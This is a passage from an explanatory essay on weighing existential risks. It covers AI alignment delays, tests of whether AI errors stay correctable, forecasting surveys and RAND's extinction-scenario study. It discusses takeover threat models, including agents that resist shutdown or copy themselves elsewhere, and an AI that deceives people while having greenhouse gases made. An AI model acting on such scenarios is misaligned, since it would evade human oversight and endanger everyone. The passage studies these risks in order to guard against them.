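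How long a delay people need depends on how close they are to solving alignment. Lifland thinks they need many years, far longer than the American lead over China, which Amodei puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Lifland therefore wants to pause AI research immediately and then try to negotiate an international slowdown, resuming slow development only if China seems determined to race. If Amodei is right that careful companies can make the risk very small, a shorter domestic slowdown might be enough. Neither can yet point to a test that would show when alignment is good enough to continue.

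### Evidence that errors are still correctable

Faster detection would be a good sign. If governments heard about serious incidents within a week, instead of two or three months, METR's time horizon would grow by only about 5% before they could respond. Investigators would also need to learn the size of an incident quickly, because a company that knows about one agent may leave hundreds of others running.

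Developers could test the third premise of the one-try argument by recording, before they trained each model, which safeguards they expected to keep working. Outside testers could then compare the predictions with what happened. A run of correct predictions would suggest that lessons carry over from one generation of models to the next, but the run would have to be long to justify much confidence. Even 20 correct predictions in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. If the predictions became less accurate as models grew more capable, developers would have a reason to stop well before anyone built a system that could take over.

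The means of correction also have to work when the AI doesn't cooperate. Companies could regularly practise shutting down a large group of agents, restoring the computers the agents had changed and checking for copies of them elsewhere. Staff would have to do this without relying on the same model for monitoring or advice. For weaknesses such as those in encryption, the test is whether people repair them faster than AI finds new ones, including on old equipment that nobody has updated for years.

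Anthropic's delay shows that a company can postpone training when nothing has gone wrong. It would be much stronger evidence if a company found a serious flaw in a nearly finished model and stopped work until outsiders agreed the flaw was gone, even while a rival was catching up.

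## Which dangers should come first?

Money and talent used to prevent one catastrophe aren't available for preventing another, so a government that wants to reduce irreversible risks has to compare AI with nuclear war, engineered pandemics and dangers that don't exist yet, such as mirror bacteria. In 2002 Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb for such choices, "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster.

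Maxipok differs from the older rule "maximin", which is to choose the action with the best worst-case outcome. No action can rule out extinction, so every action has much the same worst case, and maximin gives people no reason to be careful. Bostrom pointed out that people who followed it might as well enjoy themselves instead.

Under maxipok, all acceptable futures count equally, so a policy with a 90% chance of a mediocre but acceptable future would rank above one with an 89% chance of a wonderful future. Bostrom accepts that people have other moral aims and offers maxipok only as a way to set priorities. To use it, people also have to know which actions change the odds of an acceptable future.

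### Estimating the danger directly and indirectly

The direct way to estimate the total risk is to list the possible disasters, judge how likely each one is, and add up the probabilities. Subtracting the sum from one gives the chance of avoiding them all, provided that no more than one could happen. Otherwise, the sum overstates the risk. For example, ten independent dangers of 5% each add up to 50%, but the chance of at least one is about 40%. This method shows which danger contributes most, but it relies on guesses about future technology and, like a fault tree, can leave out an important danger.

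The indirect way starts from general facts about the world. The economist Robin Hanson's "Great Filter" argument is that, because astronomers have seen no sign of civilisations spreading through space, at least one step between a lifeless planet and a visible spacefaring civilisation must be extremely improbable. Humanity has been lucky if it has already passed that step. If the step lies ahead, almost every civilisation at our level fails, perhaps by destroying itself.

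Suppose the filter is equally likely to be any of five steps: the first self-copying molecules, complex cells, oxygen breathing, sexual reproduction, or something still to come. The chance that it lies ahead is then 20%. If a probe found bacteria that had evolved independently on Mars, the first step would look easy and the chance would rise to 25%. If the probe found animals that had passed all four earlier steps, the only remaining candidate would be the step still to come. Bostrom therefore thinks that finding life elsewhere, especially complex life, would be bad news.

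Without such a discovery, the argument is little help in judging how much danger humanity is in, and even less help in ranking dangers. An AI that destroyed its makers might itself spread through space, and astronomers have seen no sign of that either.

After weighing both kinds of evidence, Bostrom wrote that it would be "misguided" to put the probability of existential disaster below 25%. He called this a subjective opinion and gave no calculation or date, so the figure is hard to compare with later estimates for this century. He thought even a 1% probability would deserve very serious attention.

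### What another million dollars would achieve

The most likely danger isn't always the best one to work on. People who compare risks usually consider how likely a disaster is, how severe and lasting it would be, how much extra effort would help, and how neglected the problem is. Neglect matters because the first people to work on a problem can usually make the easiest improvements. In 2002 Bostrom thought a million dollars could transform research on existential risk but would make almost no difference to world peace.

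In this invented example, either danger would kill everyone, and each doubling of total spending on a danger reduces it by 10%.

| | Danger A | Danger B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction this century | 5% | 0.5% |
| Money already committed | $10 billion | $10 million |
| Increase from another $1 million | 0.01% | 10% |
| Share of the danger removed | 0.0015% | 1.4% |
| Fall in the chance of extinction | About 1 in 1.3 million | About 1 in 14,000 |

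Danger A is ten times as likely, but the million dollars does about 95 times as much good if spent on danger B. This assumes that both problems respond equally well to effort. If doubling the money for danger B reduced the danger by only 0.1%, danger A would be a slightly better choice.

The order can also depend on when the dangers might strike. Suppose danger A has a 5% chance of striking in the 2070s and danger B has a 3% chance of striking in the 2030s. A foundation has a million dollars now and will have another million in the 2060s. The first million spent on either danger removes a hundredth of its risk, and a second million spent on the same danger removes half as much. Spending both on danger A lowers the total risk by 0.075 percentage points, while spending the first on danger B and the second on danger A lowers it by 0.08. Danger B should come first, although it is less likely,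 because the second million would arrive too late to reduce it. But if protection against danger A took 40 years to build, work on it would also have to start now.

### Ord's table and the 2022 tournament

In his book *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, who helped propose the correction for flawed safety arguments, published well-known estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. The estimates are his own judgements, and he warned that the true figures could easily be three times higher or lower.

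In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more formal method, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to a post Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections, made forecasts and tried to persuade one another between June and October. For questions about the distant future, the organisers rewarded participants for accurately predicting one another's forecasts, because nobody could collect a prize after human extinction.

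| Danger | Ord: existential catastrophe by about 2120 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| All dangers, including others | 16.7% | 1% |

Ord's definition should produce higher figures because it includes permanent collapse and lock-in, whereas the tournament counted a disaster as extinction only if fewer than 5,000 people survived. That difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the figures for nuclear war are nearly the same in both columns, while Ord's figure for engineered pathogens is 330 times the superforecasters'.

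The tournament's experts gave estimates between the two. AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that experts put the chance of extinction from any cause at 6% and the chance of a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity at 20%. Superforecasters put these chances at 1% and 9%.

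The superforecasters' ranking of AI and nuclear war changed with the date and with the severity of the disaster.

| Superforecasters' median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear war kills over 10% of people | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war causes extinction | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |

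They thought nuclear war was ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to do so by 2100. A short time horizon gives more weight to state risks that people already face than to step risks they haven't reached.

Participants also allocated hypothetical money. Both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000. But when allocating $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these dangers, superforecasters in the final survey gave nuclear war the most. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters saw AI as a smaller problem overall than nuclear war, but a more underfunded one.

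### How good were the forecasters?

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI progress surprised both groups, superforecasters more than experts. On four measures of AI ability, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

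In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found a similar pattern over the following period. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, experts did better, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic.

These results are only a weak reason to take the experts' higher risk estimates seriously, because someone can be right about how fast AI will improve and wrong about how dangerous it will be. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Accuracy on those questions had no clear relationship with views on long-term risk, and individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended current trends. The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower risk estimates. Among AI experts, the top fifth on this measure put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24% instead of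 3%, but that group contained only five people.

The choice of experts matters too. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risks very seriously, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Wording can matter even more. When the organisers asked members of the public about the same kind of risk, the median estimate was 5% with one phrasing and about 1 in 15 million with another.

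### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed a panel in May and June 2026 about the chance that, by 2100, AI will kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if it can by then match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work. Experts attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI in the slow case and about two-thirds in the fast one. How high AI ranks among the dangers therefore depends heavily on how fast it improves, which forecasters have recently underestimated.

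In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report much higher figures. They asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 kinds of AI risk, let them see one another's reasons, and asked them to rate the risks again. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if no new safeguards were added. They gave the highest figure, 21.5%, to AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design.

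But a catastrophe in this study could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The panel's question used a death toll about 800 times higher, and the world could recover from either loss in this study. The study is more useful for showing where effort might help. With practical safeguards, the experts put only five risks above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, unemployment and inequality, and environmental harm.

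*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, which is higher because a minority gave very large figures. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject answered an adapted version of the question with a median of about 50%, probably in large part because worried people are more likely to attend.

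Individual estimates vary even more. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists figures as high as 99.99%, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton puts it at 10 to 20%, but says anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, also scorns people who make up a number because the question is too complicated.

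People also mean different things by "doom". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Dario Amodei gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes this as a 25% chance of human extinction, which is a much stronger claim.

The institute now also publishes risk forecasts by AI models. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how well this skill carries over to other kinds. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models the same question that AI researchers had been asked, and warns that the models' answers probably reflect published surveys. Agreement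 among the models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among 241 people who had thought about the question separately.

People can agree on which danger to address first without agreeing on a numerical estimate of the risk. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

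### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

RAND (2024) assessed AI and five other hazards, including asteroids and supervolcanoes, for the US government. In 2025, three of its researchers asked the narrower question of whether AI could cause human extinction if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they doubted probability forecasts helped policymakers. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

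- **Nuclear war:** they found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction, even with all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. The weapons couldn't hit everyone or irradiate all farmland, and the smoke would fall short of what followed the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.
- **Pathogens:** they couldn't rule out extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, so an AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
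- **Deliberate heating:** they thought a few hundred million tonnes of very powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable. An AI would have to get these made while hiding what it was doing.

The researchers concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the goal of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. Unlike an estimate of 5%, these can serve as indicators for officials to monitor. For example, officials can check whether AI-run factories and power stations still need people.

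RAND's first condition is the most disputed. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that catastrophe doesn't require hostility or an intention to harm, though their definition of catastrophe includes collapse and disempowerment as well as extinction. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI that had taken control wouldn't need to act quickly, since it could have billions of years to cause extinction. If that is right, the point of no return would come when people lost control, and the obstacles RAND found would only delay extinction. RAND also considered only three known threats, and a superintelligence might find another.

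Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development because people would lose its benefits. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the worst greenhouse gases, watching for pandemics and funding AI safety research. These measures would be useful even if AI never tried to harm anyone, so governments can justify them without agreeing on how likely AI is to do so.

### Is saving this century worth so much?

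Many people put existential risk first because the future could be extremely long. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that this reasoning works badly for anyone who thinks the risk is high and will stay high. Suppose every century has the same value *v* and the same risk *r* of ending everything, beginning with this one. The expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) / *r*.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. Eliminating this century's risk alone would raise that to five. At 1% per century, it would raise the value from 99 centuries to 100. The gain is one century in both cases, so eliminating this century's risk isn't more valuable when the risk is higher.

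The usual reply is that humanity is living through a "time of perils" that will end, perhaps because people settle other planets or a safe superintelligence protects them. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.001% in each later century, eliminating this century's risk adds 20,000 centuries to humanity's expected future. But if the risk in each later century is 1%, it adds only 20. Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown that the risk will fall so far and stay that low.

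His argument weakens the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than anything else. But the value of even one century includes the lives of everyone now alive, which is reason enough to spend a great deal on preventing extinction.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

A defender of the astronomical claim could answer that even a 1% chance of reaching a very safe future would be worth about 200 centuries. This answer relies on a small chance of a vast benefit. Such reasoning can justify almost anything, because anyone who wants money can describe a larger future. If the future could contain 10¹⁶ people, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would save 10,000 expected lives. Someone who only maximised expected lives would choose this over saving 5,000 people for certain.

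One reply is that the leading dangers aren't so improbable. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% for AI is a risk that nobody would accept on a flight. But a single donation may change that risk by only a tiny amount, so the donor still has to decide whether to act on a very small probability.

Asking for evidence that a project has the claimed effect is better than ignoring every probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. That threshold would exclude a thousand separate dangers of one in two million each, even though they add up to about one in 2,000. If the claimed effect is a one-in-a-trillion change in the risk, nobody can tell whether the project lowers the risk or raises it, so the calculation gives no reason to fund it.

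### Dangers that make a good story

Bostrom also warned of "good-story bias". If people judge what is realistic by films and novels, they will overrate dramatic disasters and underrate dull ones. A film about heroes fighting off robots is more entertaining than one about a species that dies without warning. He considered it extremely unlikely that human-like robots would exterminate humanity in a conventional war.

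Sceptics can use this bias towards good stories to question the fear of AI, since machines that turn on their makers are a very old plot, but a familiar story can still be true. The same bias would lead people to underrate AI dangers that make poor stories, such as gradual disempowerment, which has no villain and no battle.

Attention to a danger can change much faster than the danger does. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios, but the risk was presumably much the same as it had been the day before.

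A government could test its ranking for this bias by withholding the dangers' names from some assessors and telling them only the likely deaths, whether people could recover, how much warning they would have and what protection would cost. If a danger ranked much lower without its name, officials would have reason to ask whether the assessors who knew the name had extra evidence or were swayed by a more vivid story.
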